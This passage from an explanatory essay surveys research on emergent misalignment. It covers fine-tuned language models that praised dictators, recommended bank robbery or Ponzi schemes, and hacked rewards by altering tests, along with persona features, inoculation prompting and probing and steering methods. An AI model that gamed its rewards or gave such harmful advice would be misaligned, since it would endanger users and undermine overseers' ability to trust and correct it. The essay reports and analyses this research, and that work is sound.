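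Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the next step, because such an agent can behave perfectly without revealing anything about the transitions. Even a capable agent may not have learned about very rare events.

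The theorem shows that a wide enough range of goals forces an agent to learn how the things in those goals behave. It assumes that the agent observes the full state, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't. The theorem also starts from a list of states that the goals refer to. If that list merges "asleep" with "awake", the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent knows the difference.

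The danger of a missing category is therefore greatest for agents with a narrow training signal, and probably smaller for general systems such as language models. But a system with many categories can interpret the same training example in many ways, and its interpretation may affect what it learns to do in other situations.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. This effect, in which training a model on one bad behaviour changes how it behaves on unrelated subjects, is called *emergent misalignment*. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions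 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other areas. They fine-tuned some versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and others on correct answers to the same kinds of question. Only the versions trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. One that was trained on bad advice about cars told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

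To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many separate *features*. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested these by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model answers.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that the model learned about such characters from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthened the persona because a stronger persona made that advice more likely, and this also made the persona's other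 behaviour more likely.

An invented calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a network starts with odds of 999 to 1 that it is writing as a well-meaning author rather than a malicious one. A well-meaning author would produce a certain kind of flawed code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each example of that code multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability of malice rises from 0.1% to about 5% after one example and 71% after two. If the network had a category for kind but careless programmers, that category would take up some of the probability, and training on the flawed code might affect the network's other behavior less.

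Networks don't do this exact calculation, but Nadaf describes a similar *inference account*, in which bad examples are evidence about who wrote them. On the rival *accumulation account*, the changes that help a network learn its task also happen to alter other behaviour. Nadaf tested these accounts on a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), giving it identical answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions representing the kind of speaker, and these directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

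Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. This is fairly strong evidence that something already in the model helped the lesson spread. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the removal may have interfered with more than the category of speaker.

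Other research supports this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

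### Doubts about the explanation

Researchers disagree about the size and cause of the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data, and that the available internal measurements gave only limited evidence of a stable change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A single rate can also make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour.

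Other explanations don't involve a toxic persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) investigates whether the spread follows from how similarly the original model represents different examples. On this view, the effect may seem surprising only because people group the examples differently than the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, and proposes an experiment to test whether the assistant can become more like a villain without that damage.

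These explanations would call for different remedies, but in most of them the spread depends on how the network represents the examples. The main exception is the accumulation account. Nadaf's results are evidence against it but don't rule it out.

### The same behaviour under another description

If a network's categories affect what it learns, describing a behaviour differently should change how far it spreads, even if the training examples stay the same. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by adding an instruction to the training data and leaving it out when they tested the model. In a simple case, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals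 instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on unusual tastes in art and music. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, such as altering the tests a program has to pass. In all three cases, the instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

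For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned malice worked, and so did one saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors. An almost identical instruction that didn't mention errors failed, so the extra text alone can't explain the result. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. In the invented calculation, if a well-meaning author following the instruction would write flawed code 50% of the time, just as a malicious one would, each example would multiply the odds of malice by 1, and the network would learn nothing about the author.

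Researchers at Anthropic reported in late 2025 that describing reward hacking as permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting, limited how far misbehaviour spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main pattern in a simpler environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Learning to hack rewards by trial and error made models more misaligned in general, and inoculation prompting reduced this effect.

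Models can learn the same behaviour under different categories. For example, two models can practise the same trick, one as something its instructions allow and the other as cheating, and then behave differently in situations where the trick isn't available. Both models receive the same reward, so their designers couldn't detect the difference from the reward alone.

A simpler explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when it sees the instruction. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt pointed to it, and almost never after the researchers removed that text. But this can't fully explain the results of Tan and colleagues, whose models kept the narrow habit without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because their instruction targeted malice in general rather than the narrow habit.

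An experiment without training gives cleaner evidence about the effect of description, though not about learning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model eight pieces of harmful advice, either as examples of its own earlier answers or as documents, then asked it about other things. The advice and its order were the same in both formats. With financial advice, 32.4% of scored answers were misaligned after the examples and 0.7% after the documents. With sports advice, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%.

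The effect of description isn't always so clear. Nadaf failed to reproduce, in models' written answers, the contrast between training on insecure code and training on code for a security course. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the security-course version. Only a more sensitive measure, taken at the first step of training, showed that the insecure version pushed the model more strongly toward misalignment. Anthropic also warns that an effective inoculation prompt may be hard to choose in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakens the prompt's benefit.

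### Having a concept and acting on it

A language model could represent cruelty in detail without becoming any kinder as a result, just as a con artist may understand honesty very well without being honest. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether a model represents something and whether that representation affects the model's behavior.

| Test | What researchers do | What a clear result shows |
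|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations | The activations contain information about the concept |
| Steering | Add the concept's direction while the model runs | Changing that direction can change behaviour |
| Removal | Take the direction out while the model runs or trains | The behaviour depends on that direction, or on something that shares it |

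For example, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six moral concerns at each of 16 layers, using moral sentences and matched neutral ones. A successful probe shows that the activations distinguish the two kinds of sentence, but the model might never use that information. *Tracing Moral Foundations* changed the directions for moral concerns, which shifted the model's moral judgments, but this doesn't show that the same directions guide the model's conduct when nobody asks for a judgment.

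Steering and removal are stronger tests, but they can also mislead. Strong steering may produce activations that never occur in normal use, and removing a direction may damage several abilities at once. That is why Nadaf's comparison with random directions matters, and why Wang and colleagues limited their steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that two models can have similar directions for misalignment without using the same components to produce it.

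*Shallow Beliefs* gives an example of the gap. It trained models on invented documents meant to give them a belief that would stop misalignment from spreading when they learned to hack rewards. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had acquired the belief, but the misalignment spread anyway. Inoculation prompting still worked on these models. Documents did influence later learning when they were used to teach a new association rather than override an old one.

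### What changes when nobody writes the list

The basic limit on merged categories still applies to a network that has exactly the same internal state in two situations. Learning does change where the categories come from and how people can find and correct them.

Nobody at OpenAI decided to group bad advice about cars with bank robbery, which makes it harder to argue that representations only reflect their designers' values. The values of many writers are still involved, since their stories about villains probably helped form the category. Whether the objective or the categories come first also seems to vary. In MuZero, the objective comes first and shapes the categories, while in emergent misalignment, categories from earlier training appear to shape what the model later pursues.

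A learned category can also change without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the usual tests still found no misalignment. Such changes may be easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced one model's misalignment score to 0.1%. But *An Emergent Mirage* found that a similarly fast recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers, so a quick recovery doesn't always show that the change has been reversed.

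Learned categories are also harder to find. Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the four classes in Uber's software and see which one the software had chosen at each moment. Wang and colleagues had to search millions of features and interpret the important ones from examples, and they already knew which misbehaviour they wanted to explain. They are unsure how well the method would find a problem nobody had noticed.

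The difficulty may depend on the subject. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an informal essay, suggests that advanced AI will probably keep recognisable categories for everyday things such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to identify them. The essay also suggests that AI may invent concepts in physics and mathematics that people have never needed. A nurse could test whether a robot notices sleeping patients by watching it pass some, but it's much less clear what she should test for if the robot sorts patients in a way no person has thought of.
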